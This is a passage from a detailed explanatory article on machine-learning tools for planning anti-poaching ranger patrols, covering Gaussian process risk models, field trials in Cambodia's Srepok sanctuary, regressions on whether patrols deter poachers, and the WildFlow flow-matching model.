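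More exactly, a Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the scores of any group of cells jointly follow a normal distribution. A formula called the kernel determines how closely the scores of two cells are tied together. A common choice is

k = exp(−d² ÷ 2ℓ²)

where *d* is the difference between the two cells' features and ℓ controls how fast similarity fades. The kernel is 1 for identical cells and close to 0 for very different ones. It compares features instead of positions on the map, so a find on one riverbank can raise the predicted risk on a similar riverbank 40 km away.

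Suppose every score starts with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and one cell's score turns out to be 1.5. Another cell with similarity *k* to it then has an average score of 1.5k and a variance of 1 − k².

| Similarity to the known cell | Average score | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.99 |

As cells become less similar to the known one, the average returns to its starting value and the variance grows.

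A Gaussian process classifier turns the scores into probabilities with the same logistic formula as CAPTURE, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 1.5 means 82%. Rangers record only whether they found something, so the software has to estimate which scores would best explain the labels. It can only approximate them, because no exact formula exists. With standard methods, processing ten times as many records takes about a thousand times as long.

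The classifier can give two cells the same risk even when only one prediction is based on records from similar cells. Suppose one cell lies midway between two known cells with scores of 1 and −1, and has a similarity of 0.9 to each. Its average score is 0 and its variance is only 0.02. A cell unlike anything on record also has an average score of 0, but its variance is 1. The classifier gives both cells a 50% risk.

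The variance does not capture every source of error. If rangers have made many short searches in one kind of terrain and missed the snares there, a Gaussian process trained on those records will predict low risk with little uncertainty. Xu and colleagues therefore still needed iWare-E's filter, which discards negatives from searches below a series of effort thresholds.

### Changes to iWare-E

Each learner in the new version is a bagged ensemble of Gaussian process classifiers. Xu and colleagues also changed how iWare-E sets its thresholds. The original spaced them evenly from 0 to 7.5 km of patrol effort, so an interval such as 5 to 6 km might contain very few cells, and all of those might be negative. The new version uses percentiles of patrol effort, so each step up removes a similar number of records. The researchers then only have to choose the number of learners. They used 20 in the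 Ugandan parks and 10 in Srepok.

They choose the learners' voting weights by five-fold cross-validation. They split the training records into five parts, predict each part with learners trained on the other four, and look for the weights that give the lowest log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If rangers find a snare in a cell, the log loss is 0.7 for a predicted probability of 50% and 4.6 for one of 1%.

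Because positives are so rare in Srepok, Xu and colleagues also trained each bagged classifier on a sample that left out most of the negatives. This raised AUC in Srepok by an average of 15%. But with so many negatives removed, the predicted probabilities no longer match how often rangers find something, so they are more useful for ranking cells than for forecasting the number of finds.

### Scores in three parks

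Xu and colleagues tested each model on three different years per park. They also tested models trained only on data from Srepok's dry season (November to April), because many of the park's rivers are impassable in the wet season. The table shows average AUC.

| Records | Bagged trees | Bagged Gaussian processes | iWare-E with trees | iWare-E with Gaussian processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | 0.599 | 0.633 | 0.699 | 0.697 |
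| Queen Elizabeth | 0.626 | 0.635 | 0.720 | 0.721 |
| Srepok, all year | 0.648 | 0.619 | 0.716 | 0.784 |
| Srepok, dry season | 0.501 | 0.626 | 0.622 | 0.757 |

In Uganda, iWare-E performed the same with trees as with Gaussian processes. In Srepok, Gaussian processes scored 0.07 higher over the whole year and 0.135 higher in the dry season. A possible reason is that a Gaussian process slightly raises the risk of all similar cells after a single find, while a tree needs several finds on one side of a cut-off to learn from them.

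The Srepok scores are based on very few finds. The dry-season records contain 76 positives in six years, or about 13 per test year, so an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08. Gaussian processes led by at least 0.098 in all three dry-season tests, so that lead is probably real. The whole-year lead is less certain, because trees did better in 2016. In an earlier round of the same team's tests, which still used current patrol effort as a feature, trees scored 0.75 in Srepok and Gaussian processes scored 0.74. Gaussian processes also did less well when Kong and colleagues retested the older models in 2025.

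### Why the variance of a forest was no substitute

Bagged trees also give an apparent measure of uncertainty, the variance among the individual trees' predictions. Xu and colleagues compared this with the variance from Gaussian processes, using one learner trained for Murchison Falls. The correlation between predicted risk and its variance was 0.979 for bagged trees and −0.198 for Gaussian processes.

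The high correlation is roughly what simple voting would produce. If a share *p* of the trees votes for an attack, the variance of the votes is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when *p* is 10% and 0.21 when it is 30%. The variance therefore rises with the prediction as long as most cells have a low risk, and a planner that avoided high-variance cells would be avoiding the cells with the highest risk. The variance of the Gaussian process is mostly separate information, since its correlation of −0.198 with the prediction means the prediction accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the variance.

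The variance is not necessarily correct just because it is separate from the prediction, since random numbers would be separate too. A direct test would check whether predictions with a high variance are wrong more often, but Xu and colleagues do not report one. The variance in their maps does follow a sensible pattern. It is highest in the south-east of Murchison Falls, where rangers have seldom patrolled, and it rises when the model makes predictions for levels of patrol effort that are rare in the records.

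### Planning around uncertain cells

The patrol planner uses the variance to favour predictions with more evidence behind them. As before, it looks for routes that start and end at a patrol post, but now it maximises the sum over all cells of

U = g − βgν

where *g* is the predicted chance that rangers find poaching at a given level of effort, ν is the variance rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how cautious the plan should be. At β = 0 the planner ignores uncertainty. Suppose a team has time to visit only one of two cells.

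| | Cell P | Cell Q |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a find | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Uncertainty | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Value at β = 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Value at β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.135 |
| Value at β = 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An incautious planner sends the team to P and a fully cautious one sends it to Q.

Xu and colleagues write that this approach increases the detection of snares by 30% on average, and they repeat the figure on a conference poster. The figure comes from calculations, with no rangers involved. For each patrol post, the researchers calculated a cautious plan and an ordinary plan, scored both with the cautious formula, and divided the cautious plan's score by the ordinary plan's. In the example, the cautious plan scores 0.12 and the ordinary plan 0.06, which counts as a 100% improvement even though the cautious plan has a lower predicted chance of a find (0.15, compared with 0.20).

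This is a general feature of the calculation. The cautious plan is by definition the one that scores best on the cautious formula, so the ratio cannot fall below 1 if the software finds the best plans. The ordinary plan already maximises predicted finds, so no cautious plan can beat it on that measure. Cautious plans might still lead to more finds in practice if the model tends to overestimate risk in cells where it has little data. Only a field test comparing the two kinds of plan could show that, and the trials in Srepok did not include one.

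The researchers point out that the ratio can help decide where to collect more data. If it is close to 1 for a patrol post, better data would hardly change the plan. If it is large, the ordinary plan depends on poorly known cells, and sending a patrol to collect data there could be worthwhile.

### Patrolling to learn

A cautious planner, which penalizes uncertainty, sends fewer patrols to little-known cells, so they tend to stay little known. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2021) adds a bonus for uncertainty instead. It treats patrol planning as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler may lose money now by trying an unfamiliar machine, but may learn that it pays better than the others.

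Their method ranks each cell by an upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of how often patrols would find something there. A basic version adds to the cell's average

√(3 ln t ÷ 2n)

where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* the number of visits to the cell. After 500 daily rounds, a cell with 100 visits and finds on 20% of them has a bound of 0.20 + 0.31, or 0.51. A cell with 25 visits and finds on 10% has a bound of 0.10 + 0.61, or 0.71, so the rangers go there. If its true rate really is 10%, they would need about 32 more visits before its bound dropped below that of the better cell.

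No park can spare that many patrols, so the researchers' algorithm, LIZARD, also uses data from similar cells. Suppose a third cell has almost the same features as the little-known one and has a bound of 0.35 after 150 visits. If the difference in features can change the rate of finds by at most 0.05, the little-known cell's bound cannot exceed 0.40, so the rangers go to the better cell at once. The kernel of a Gaussian process also relies on the idea that similar terrain has similar risk. LIZARD also assumes that more effort never leads to fewer finds.

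LIZARD uses finds from old patrol records to calculate the averages but ignores past visits when it calculates the bonus. Rangers have mostly visited cells where they expected poachers, so counting those visits in full would give the largest bonuses to the cells they had neglected, and the algorithm would begin by sending patrols to many places that rangers had good reason to avoid.

In a simulator built from real poaching data, a planner that relied only on past records needed six years of data to identify the 10 most important of 100 targets. The bandit algorithm LIZARD outperformed earlier ones on data from Cambodia. But it assumes that, at a given level of patrol effort, the chance of finding evidence of poaching in a cell doesn't depend on how often rangers have already been there. That assumption would fail if poachers learned to avoid patrols.

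The better approach depends on what a park needs. Managers who want to remove as many snares as possible this season have a reason to be cautious, while a new park with few records has more to gain from exploring. The field trials in Srepok were closer to exploration, since they took rangers to places they had rarely patrolled.

### Four months in Srepok

Xu and colleagues trained iWare-E with Gaussian processes on dry-season records from January 2015 to April 2018, divided into two-month periods. They averaged the predictions over blocks of 3 by 3 cells and discarded the half of the blocks with the most past patrol effort. They classed blocks in the top fifth of predicted risk as high-risk, those in the middle fifth as medium-risk and those in the bottom fifth as low-risk. They left out the other two fifths, which kept the groups well apart. The park manager asked for blocks near roads and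 inside the core protection zone, and the researchers chose five from each group.

Seventy-two rangers, in teams of eight, started patrolling in December 2018. They had GPS coordinates for the centre of each block but did not know its risk group. The table shows the results up to the end of January 2019. A find is again a cell where rangers saw signs of poaching.

| Risk group | Cells patrolled | Finds | Km patrolled | Km per cell | Finds per cell | Finds per km |
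|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 42 | 14 | 103.8 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.135 |
| Medium | 40 | 5 | 111.4 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 0.045 |
| Low | 36 | 0 | 84.1 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |

In February and March, rangers made 7 finds in 22 high-risk cells, 2 finds in 25 medium-risk cells and none in the low-risk blocks. They covered 71.5 km in the high-risk blocks and about 159 km in the medium- and low-risk blocks combined. Over both trials, they made 0.12 finds per kilometre in high-risk blocks and 0.02 elsewhere.

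These results are clearer than those from Murchison Falls, where the ranking depended on whether one divided by cells or by kilometres. In Srepok, both measures give the same ranking. The rangers also spread their effort fairly evenly in the first trial, so there is no sign that they guessed which blocks were high-risk. The researchers had dropped the most heavily patrolled blocks, so the model could not succeed just by selecting the areas that rangers already patrolled most.

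Xu and colleagues report p-values of 0.023 and 0.007 for the two trials. The same test applied to the first trial's counts gives about 0.0003, so the published p-value seems to understate the evidence. However, the test again ignores the clustering of snares. Each block has nine cells, so the 14 high-risk finds came from at least two of the five blocks, but the exact number can't be worked out from the published totals. The trials also did not compare Gaussian processes with trees, which might have picked much the same blocks.

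The researchers' conclusion that rangers can confidently spend less time in low-risk areas is slightly too strong. Rangers found nothing in 36 low-risk cells, but the true rate of finds could still be as high as about 8%. At the detection rate from the first Cambodian experiment with planted snares, a patrol of 2.3 km has about a 23% chance of finding a given snare. Up to a third of the low-risk cells could therefore have held one snare each. There was evidently less poaching in those blocks than in the high-risk ones, but if rangers stopped patrolling them, they would no longer know whether that was still true.

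In the first two months of the trial, rangers found signs of poaching in 16% of the cells they patrolled in the selected blocks. This is surprisingly high compared with the dry-season records, where only 0.25% of rows are positive, although average patrol effort was slightly higher (3.0 km per cell, compared with 2.5 km in the trial). Even the medium-risk blocks had a rate about 50 times that of the records. Poaching may have increased, or rangers may have searched far more carefully when they had coordinates to check than they did on ordinary patrols.

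The records may also be missing many finds. Rangers told the researchers that they usually removed 200 to 300 snares a month, or at least 2,400 a year, yet six years of records contain only 155 rows with signs of poaching. One row can cover a long line of snares, but 155 still seems very low. If many finds were not recorded, the AUC scores for Srepok measure how well the models predict an incomplete set of labels. The field trials are then the better evidence, because they did not depend on old labels to judge the predictions.

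### A thousand snares in a month

In the first month of the trials, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, three to five times their usual number. They also confiscated a firearm and a saw. Xu and colleagues write that each snare removed potentially saved an animal's life, and they present the month as a success for data-driven patrols.

Like INTERCEPT's one-month test, this one had no control group, so we don't know how many snares the rangers would have removed without the predictions. The sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016, so an average that includes earlier years would set the baseline too low. If doubling the number of rangers doubled the number of snares removed, the usual 200 to 300 would become 400 to 600, and the rangers would have removed about twice as many as expected that month. December also falls in the dry season, when rangers can reach more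 of the park.

Many of the snares may have come from outside the selected blocks. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but only 19 cells in the blocks had finds in all of December and January, so at least 13 of the 32 were probably outside the blocks. The difference between high-risk and low-risk blocks is much better evidence for the model than the total number of snares.

Tambe later made a larger claim, telling Mongabay in 2020 that rangers in Cambodia had reported finding 5 to 20 times as many snares with PAWS as without it. The published figures support at most the bottom of that range, even before accounting for the larger ranger force. Removing more snares also does not show that wildlife is recovering. A spokesman for Cambodia's environment ministry said in The Phnom Penh Post that endangered animals in Srepok and another sanctuary were still declining because of snares,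 shotguns and hunting dogs, although vultures were returning to Srepok.

### From a field test to SMART

The researchers wanted to bring PAWS to far more parks by building it into SMART. Harvard SEAS's *Outsmarting poachers* (2019) announced the plan and described PAWS as ready for use in reserves around the world. Xu and colleagues wrote of expanding it to 800 parks, which was the number of parks using SMART, whether or not they had asked for predictions.

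Xu and Tambe rode with the Srepok rangers in 2019 and learned that the patrol planner needed more work. Mongabay reported that rangers followed clues such as trampled grass and seldom kept to one path, so prescribing an exact route was unrealistic. Teams also camped on patrols lasting several days, so it was useful to recommend campsites with running water. As of November 2020, the risk maps were due in the next version of SMART, but the route planner was still unfinished.

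Some people outside the project doubted that it deserved priority. Laure Joanny, a University of Sheffield researcher who studied law enforcement technology in conservation, worried that PAWS would draw money and training away from work on why people poach, including poverty and grievances over local rules. Joanny also thought that rangers might see the use of PAWS as a sign of low confidence in their ability. In a study in Indonesia, many rangers said after a workshop that they were willing to use PAWS, but those who had resisted the technology from the start engaged less.

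SMART 7 appeared in September 2021 with a beta (test) version of a tool that WCS's *SMART Technology Transforms Conservation* calls SMART Predictive Patrol Planning and credits to Harvard and Microsoft's AI for Earth programme. By then more than 1,000 sites used SMART. SMART's list of new features for version 7 does not include predictive planning, so the tool may not have been prominent to ordinary users.

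Researchers also took PAWS to Rio Bravo, a private reserve of about 1,050 square kilometres in Belize, where the main threats were illegal logging and hunting with guns. There was no snaring, so the earlier field tests were little guide to how well the predictions would work there. SMART describes a patrol to areas that the model rated high-risk, some of which the rangers already knew well. The patrol recorded bait left by hunters and signs of logging, but SMART doesn't mention any visits to low-risk areas for comparison.

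A 2023 EECS Rising Stars profile of Lily Xu lists field tests in Cambodia, visits to Belize and Uganda, and large-scale deployment with SMART. None of these accounts gives the number of parks that have run the predictions or compares the predictions with what rangers later found. The trials that ended in March 2019 are therefore still the best field evidence for this version of PAWS, although the software has since been offered much more widely.

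According to Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026), SMART is merging with EarthRanger, a system for following patrols and wildlife in real time, to form a product called SERCA. The release of SERCA was due to begin before the end of 2026, with SMART to be phased out as its functions moved across. At the time of the article, 1,200 sites in more than 100 countries used SMART, but Rony García of the Wildlife Conservation Society in Guatemala complained that very few people analysed the data they collected. The article does not mention PAWS or whether SERCA will include its predictions.

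## Whether poachers respond to patrols

A security game assumes that attackers react to the defender. Players in the laboratory games did, but they could read the patrol probabilities on a screen. Poachers have to judge from footprints, missing snares and what other people tell them. If poachers don't react, rangers need only an accurate map of where poachers go. Critchlow's patrol trial in Queen Elizabeth relied on such a map because, as the University of York explained, poaching locations there had not varied significantly from year to year. That stability doesn't establish that poachers ignore patrols, because poachers who avoided rangers would also keep returning to the same places if the rangers' routes stayed much the same.

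If poachers do react to patrols, acting on a forecast changes the poaching it predicted. Suppose a model correctly predicts snares in a valley, rangers start patrolling there and the poachers stay away, so the patrols find nothing. A test against those records would count the prediction as a false alarm, and a model trained on them would rate the valley as safe, although it is safe only while the patrols continue.

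### Regressions on Ugandan records

In *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020), Xu and colleagues looked for a reaction in patrol records from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls for 2010 to 2016. For each 1 km cell, they calculated the kilometres patrolled and counted the signs of illegal activity found, by month, quarter and year. They modelled the probability of a find using the same logistic formula as CAPTURE, with

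z = aᵢ + βeₜ + γeₜ₋₁

where eₜ is patrol effort in the current period and eₜ₋₁ is effort in the previous one. The weight β reflects how much easier it is to find something with more walking. If patrols deter poachers, γ should be negative. Each cell *i* has its own baseline aᵢ, so the model in effect compares a cell with itself at other times.

The table shows the results for Queen Elizabeth. Effort is in standard deviations, and the third column shows γ as a change in the odds of a find. The last column comes from a second regression, with past finds in place of past effort.

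| Past period, current period | Weight on past effort (γ) | Change in odds | Weight on past finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, 1 month | −0.165 | −15% | −0.135 |
| 3 months, 3 months | −0.077 | −7% | −0.097 |
| 1 year, 1 month | −0.217 | −20% | −0.307 |
| 1 year, 3 months | −0.042 | −4% | −0.186 |
| 1 year, 1 year | −0.306 | −26% | −0.516 |

All the weights on past effort are negative. In the quarterly data, one standard deviation of past effort is 1.37 km, so an extra kilometre of patrol last quarter lowers the odds of a find this quarter by about 5%, while an extra kilometre this quarter raises them by 54%.

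The second regression tests how poachers might learn about patrols. Poachers seldom meet rangers, and only 111 of 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth were direct sightings of poachers. Xu and colleagues therefore suggested that poachers notice when their snares disappear, and concluded that what rangers find deters poachers more than how far rangers walk. The weights are consistent with this conclusion in four of the five rows, but not in the monthly data.

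The results for Murchison Falls may not independently confirm those for Queen Elizabeth, because the two sets are suspiciously similar. The yearly weights for both parks are 2.159 on current effort and −0.306 on past effort. The other two rows for Murchison Falls nearly match rows for Queen Elizabeth with different time periods. Two parks with such different rates of finds are unlikely to produce the same numbers, so one park's data may have been used twice by mistake.

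### What the regressions control for

Rangers patrol where they expect poachers. The baselines account for this only when the differences between cells are permanent, as when a river always attracts snares. If antelope gather in a cell for one season, poachers and then rangers may follow them. When the antelope leave, finds fall after a period of heavy patrolling, which looks like deterrence. A longer-lasting surge would instead hide deterrence. The formula also has no term for the season or year, so a park-wide trend in poaching could affect γ.

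The model includes current effort. Xu and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis by Ford for leaving it out. Ford saw finds fall where rangers reduced their effort from high to low, but rangers who walk less also find less. Xu and colleagues' correction is only approximate, because it assumes a particular relation between how much rangers walk and how much they find. If that relation overstates finds in heavily patrolled cells, and those cells were also heavily patrolled in the previous period, past effort may get a negative weight to compensate.

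The model does not distinguish between deterring poachers and removing their snares. At the detection rate from the first Cambodian experiment, patrolling an extra kilometre uncovers about 10% of the snares in a cell. If half of this quarter's snares were already there last quarter, an extra kilometre of patrolling last quarter would leave about 5% fewer snares now, even if poachers had not noticed the patrol. This is about the size of the effect in the quarterly data.

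The regression on past finds can also show deterrence where there is none. Suppose rangers found snares in a cell in two of seven years, purely by chance. The chance of a find is then 1 in 6 in the year after a find, but 2 in 6 in the year after a year without one. Because the model compares each cell with its own average, finds would appear to deter poachers. The bias is worst when cells have few finds, as most do here. It can also affect the weight on past effort if rangers return to places where they found something.

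### Displacement to neighbouring cells

Deterred poachers may leave the park or set their snares elsewhere in it. The 2020 paper tests for this by adding past finds in neighbouring cells to its model, although its text sometimes describes these finds as patrol effort. A positive weight on neighbours' finds is weak evidence that poachers moved, because a gang working across several cells would also produce one.

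Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, used past effort in the neighbouring cells instead:

z = aᵢ + βeₜ(i) + γeₜ₋₁(i) + η Σⱼ eₜ₋₁(j)

where *j* runs over the cells around *i*. For the eight adjacent cells in Queen Elizabeth, γ is −0.098 and η is 0.696. Weights for larger neighbourhoods are also positive. Xu and colleagues conclude that patrols reduce poaching where rangers go and push some of it into nearby cells. (This γ is close to the 2020 weight on past finds, −0.097, and further from the one on past effort, −0.077, so the regression may still have used finds for the cell itself.)

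Taken literally, the weights imply far too much displacement. If effort rises by one standard deviation in one cell, that cell's *z* falls by 0.098, while the *z* of each of its eight neighbours rises by at least an eighth of 0.696, for a total of at least 0.696. The effect is smallest when effort in the eight neighbours always rises and falls together. If the cells are about equally risky, the patrol adds at least seven times as much poaching nearby as it prevents. Poachers moving next door could not add more poaching there than the patrol prevented. More likely, rangers send more patrols to a whole district when they expect poaching there, and then find it.

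Patrols may still displace some poaching. But Dobson and colleagues point out that criminologists have found limited evidence of displacement in cities, where policing one area sometimes also reduces crime in the surrounding streets.

### Why finds per kilometre can mislead

Ecologists had usually looked for deterrence by tracking finds per unit of effort over time or plotting them against effort. This measure can fall even if the number of snares stays the same. If a cell always holds ten snares, then at the Cambodian detection rate rangers find 4.2 of them in 5 km of patrol and 6.7 in 10 km. Finds per kilometre drop from 0.85 to 0.67 because detection rises more slowly as patrols get longer. The measure can also fall because animals migrate, demand for meat drops or poachers hide their snares better, and it can rise because rangers have learned where to look.

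Dobson and colleagues address this problem by comparing changes in patrol effort with later changes in finds per kilometre. Suppose patrols increase every month while a falling price for bushmeat steadily reduces poaching. A plot of finds per kilometre against effort would slope downward, which looks like deterrence. A differenced plot cancels out steady trends, so it shows whether finds per kilometre fall by more than usual after months when effort rose by more than usual.

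The researchers tested the method on simulated poaching in which patrols reduced offences by at most 20%, while unrelated trends changed them by up to 50%. The ordinary plots gave at least one wrong diagnosis under each of three patterns of patrolling. The differenced plots sloped downwards when there was deterrence and were flat when there was none. But the method worked well only when the researchers knew how long poachers took to react. With the correct delay, changes in effort explained 89% of the variation in the simulations with deterrence. This fell to 10% when effort was averaged over five periods instead.

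*Evidence of deterrence from patrol data* (Dancer, Keane and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to 7,082 real patrols in four unnamed parks in Africa and South-East Asia. It tested snares and sightings of people separately, over periods of 14, 28 and 42 days. In 3 of the 24 tests, finds fell significantly after effort rose. One of these was for snares in one park, and the other two were for people in two other parks. Chance would produce fewer than one such result on average, so the results are suggestive of deterrence. But each effect appeared at only one of the three intervals, and two disappeared when the researchers counted every snare or person instead of the number of cells with any.

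Dancer and colleagues call the effect on snares strong because one extra percentage point of patrol coverage predicted a fall of 0.010 in a rate that averaged 0.014. The slope is probably in different units, since otherwise two extra points would end snaring in a park where coverage typically varied by 16 points. The researchers are more cautious about what caused the declines, writing that the plots cannot show whether poaching decreased or moved, and that a flat plot does not prove that deterrence is absent.

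### Removal or deterrence in Rwanda

Moore's study of Nyungwe shows that raw counts can be badly misleading. Rangers recorded 2,759 signs of poaching in 2006 and 9,473 in 2015. Yet Moore and colleagues estimate that the share of cells under threat fell from 69% to 58% over roughly the same period. They also estimate that a patrol's chance of detecting a threat rose from 6% to 13%, which would explain the higher counts. They attribute this increase to experience, but mention that the affected cells may also have held more snares. If so, poaching could have become more concentrated without declining.

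In this study, one patrol had about a 10% chance of detecting any threat in a cell that was under threat that year. Cells received about 11 visits a year on average, which would give a 68% chance of at least one detection. Xu and colleagues cite the study for the claim that rangers remove only about 10% of snares, and argue that deterrence must therefore be the main benefit of patrols. But neither the 10% nor the 68% is the share of snares removed. Dobson and colleagues calculated something closer to that share from another set of patrol records, and got 6% per period.

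Moore and colleagues found that threats were more likely to disappear from cells that rangers visited more often, but they found no discernible effect of visits on whether threats appeared in new places. If threats disappeared mainly because poachers feared rangers, rather than because rangers removed snares, one would expect fewer new threats too.

### A field test as a natural experiment

Assigning patrols at random would best avoid these problems. The next best option is a natural experiment, in which something other than poaching changes where rangers go. *Patrols Deter Poachers* (Guo, Xu and Perrault, 2022) used an earlier field test in Murchison Falls that had sent rangers to places they seldom visited.

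Researchers matched grid cells that were similar in past patrols, predicted risk, and distance to the boundary and patrol posts, but that received different amounts of patrolling during the test. They used a neural network to estimate how the chance of detecting snares rises with patrol effort, and a Bayesian model used that estimate to infer where snares were present but missed. Each extra unit of patrolling during the test lowered the odds of poaching afterwards by 27% (95% confidence interval 5% to 44%).

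This is stronger evidence than the 2020 regressions because the field test changed patrols for a reason outside the rangers' usual routine, and because the outcome is estimated poaching rather than finds. The test was not a randomised trial, though. *On the Effect of Ranger Patrols on Deterring Poaching* (Guo, 2022) describes the test sites as randomly selected, but in the iWare-E trial, which appears to be the same test, researchers chose the blocks by predicted risk and rangers did not reach all of them, so the rangers' own choices could still affect the comparison.

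An undated talk abstract on OxTalks describes what seems to be a later version of this analysis, using 12 years of records from the same conservation area. The estimated effect is larger, with an extra kilometre of patrol in a cell reducing the probability of poaching there in the next month by 45%. Removing snares could hardly explain that, since rangers probably find only about a tenth of them by patrolling an extra kilometre. If the estimate is right, most of the effect must come from poachers changing their behaviour.

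Poaching could fall in a patrolled cell without falling across the whole park, and there is little evidence on park-wide effects. In *The evidence base for ranger patrol effectiveness in conservation*, Rytwinski, Pickles and colleagues (2026) found only 15 of 57 studies usable. Wildlife was generally more abundant where or when there were patrols, but other protection measures were often in place too, and the researchers could not confirm that patrols were the cause. ICCS's *Dehorning rhinos drastically reduces poaching* summarises a study of rhino reserves where rangers, tracking dogs, helicopters and cameras helped bring about more than 700 arrests. The study found no statistical evidence that these measures significantly reduced poaching. Rhino horn is worth far more than bushmeat, though, so rhino poachers may accept risks that people setting snares would not.

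### Several claims to be first

Xu and colleagues claimed in 2020, and again in 2021, to be the first to find evidence that patrols deter poachers, but Nguyen and colleagues had made a similar claim for CAPTURE in 2016. Xu and colleagues also wrote in 2020 that CAPTURE leaves ranger effort out of poachers' decisions, which is incorrect because its attack layer includes patrol coverage.

The 2020 evidence is still better than CAPTURE's. CAPTURE's patrol weight was unstable and applied to patrols in the same period, whereas the 2020 regressions use earlier patrols and give every cell its own baseline. Their patrol weights are all negative, but the five divisions of time use the same records, so they are not five separate tests. CAPTURE has one advantage, which is that it is designed to estimate attacks that rangers missed. The natural experiment combines that advantage with a better source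 of variation in patrols. Its researchers claim the first causal evidence, and their claim is more defensible than the earlier ones.

### Planning for poachers who may move

The 2021 paper uses its regressions to build a simulated park for MIRROR, a patrol planner that allows for uncertainty about poachers' behavior. MIRROR looks for the plan with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between a plan's result and the best result any plan could achieve against the same poacher behavior.

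A planner could apply the same rule to whether poachers move at all. Suppose these numbers of animals survive under two plans.

| Plan | Poachers stay | Poachers move |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate patrols on hot spots | 90 | 60 |
| Spread patrols out | 70 | 65 |

The maximum regret is 5 animals for concentrating patrols and 20 for spreading them, so the minimax regret rule favours concentration. A planner that considered only the worst case would spread the patrols, because the worst-case result is 65 animals with spreading and 60 with concentration. MIRROR's simulated poachers always avoid cells that rangers have recently patrolled and always become more active in neighbouring cells, so its plans depend on a displacement effect that the regressions probably overstate.

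## WildFlow, a generative model that retests the older ones

The regressions behind MIRROR give past patrol effort the same weight in every cell. Kong and colleagues argue that linear models and decision trees are too simple to capture how poaching spreads over a landscape and shifts when rangers move. Their model, WildFlow, appeared in August 2025. It uses flow matching, a technique from image and video generation, to produce a risk map for a group of cells at once.

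### Flow matching

A generative model learns from examples to produce new examples of the same kind. In flow matching, a sample starts in a simple distribution, usually random noise, and moves gradually until it resembles the training examples. A neural network supplies a velocity for every position and every time from 0 to 1. Together these velocities form a velocity field. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, describe a simple way to train the network:

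1. Draw a random starting point x₀ and a random training example x₁.
2. Pick a random time *s* and go that share of the way along the straight line between them, to x = (1 − s)x₀ + s x₁.
3. Give the network *x* and *s*, and penalise the squared difference between its output and x₁ − x₀, the velocity that covers the whole line in one unit of time.

Suppose the starting point is −0.5 and the example is 2. At time 0.4 the sample is at 0.5, and the correct velocity is 2.5. Another line, from 1.5 to −1, passes through 0.5 at the same time with a velocity of −2.5. The network's input is the same in both cases, so it learns the average velocity of all the lines that pass through that point at that time. Following these averages still turns the starting distribution into the target distribution, though a given point may not end at the example it was paired with.

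The software generates a sample by drawing a new starting point and moving it in small steps, using the network to compute the velocity at each step.

Diffusion models are an older method related to flow matching. They add noise to the training examples step by step and learn to reverse the process, so they have to start from noise. Flow matching can start from any distribution, and WildFlow uses this flexibility.

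### From a linear prediction to a risk map

WildFlow gives every cell a score ψ for each month and converts it into a probability of poaching with the same logistic formula as CAPTURE. The flow moves the scores of all cells in a group simultaneously. A graph neural network computes each score's velocity by combining the cell's data with data from adjacent cells, so a high score in one cell can affect its neighbours.

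The inputs include elevation, surface water, distances to rivers, patrol posts and villages, monthly rainfall, temperature and plant growth, and the previous month's patrol effort. They do not include past finds, although Critchlow and colleagues had concluded that recent activity was the best guide to future activity.

Kong and colleagues train on at most three years of records, which is very little for a generative model. They therefore start the flow from a simple linear model's prediction plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the linear model gives a cell a score of −1, or a 27% chance of poaching, the noise rarely moves that chance outside the range from 23% to 31%. The network then only has to learn to correct the linear model.

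A separate detector uses terrain and the kilometres walked to estimate the chance that each ranger visit finds poaching if there is any. Suppose the flow raises the cell's score from −1 to −0.2, a 45% chance of poaching, because its neighbours are at high risk. Rangers visit twice, with detection chances of 20% and 30%. If there is poaching, they have a 44% chance of finding it on at least one visit, so the forecast probability of a find is 0.45 × 0.44, or 20%.

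In principle, a model that generates whole maps can represent how poaching in one place depends on poaching in another. Suppose poachers use either the north valley or the south valley in a given month, but never both. The model can generate some maps with poaching in the north and others with poaching in the south, while a model that treats cells separately can only give each valley a 50% risk. Kong and colleagues scored the cells individually, so their test could not measure this ability.

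### Training without a true map

Flow matching needs examples of what it should produce, but nobody has a true map of past poaching. Kong and colleagues therefore train WildFlow in two stages:

1. A second network, the encoder, estimates each cell's score for a past month from its landscape, that month's patrol effort and whether rangers found anything. The researchers train it together with the detector, using an occupancy likelihood like the ecologists'.
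2. They freeze the encoder and detector and use the encoder's maps as the training examples for the flow. The flow does not see the month's finds or patrols, and forecasts do not use the encoder.

A weakness of the first stage is that its encoder receives the rangers' finds as input and can maximize the likelihood by copying them. This is because a record of "nothing found" is most probable when the chance of poaching is zero, and a find is most probable when the chance is one. An encoder that copied the finds would set the chance of poaching to zero wherever rangers missed a snare, which is the error the detector is supposed to correct. An ordinary occupancy model avoids this because its presence layer does not take the finds as input.

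In the earlier example, 30% of cells hold snares and a single visit finds them 40% of the time, so rangers make finds in 12% of cells. With a copying encoder, the flow would learn to place snares in only 12% of cells. The detector would be trained only on cells with finds, so it would estimate a detection rate of 100%. The forecast of finds would still correctly average 12%, but the map of poaching would be badly wrong.

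The encoder also uses data from neighbouring cells, which may prevent it from copying perfectly. Kong and colleagues do not report what the encoder estimates for cells where rangers found nothing, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### Eight test years

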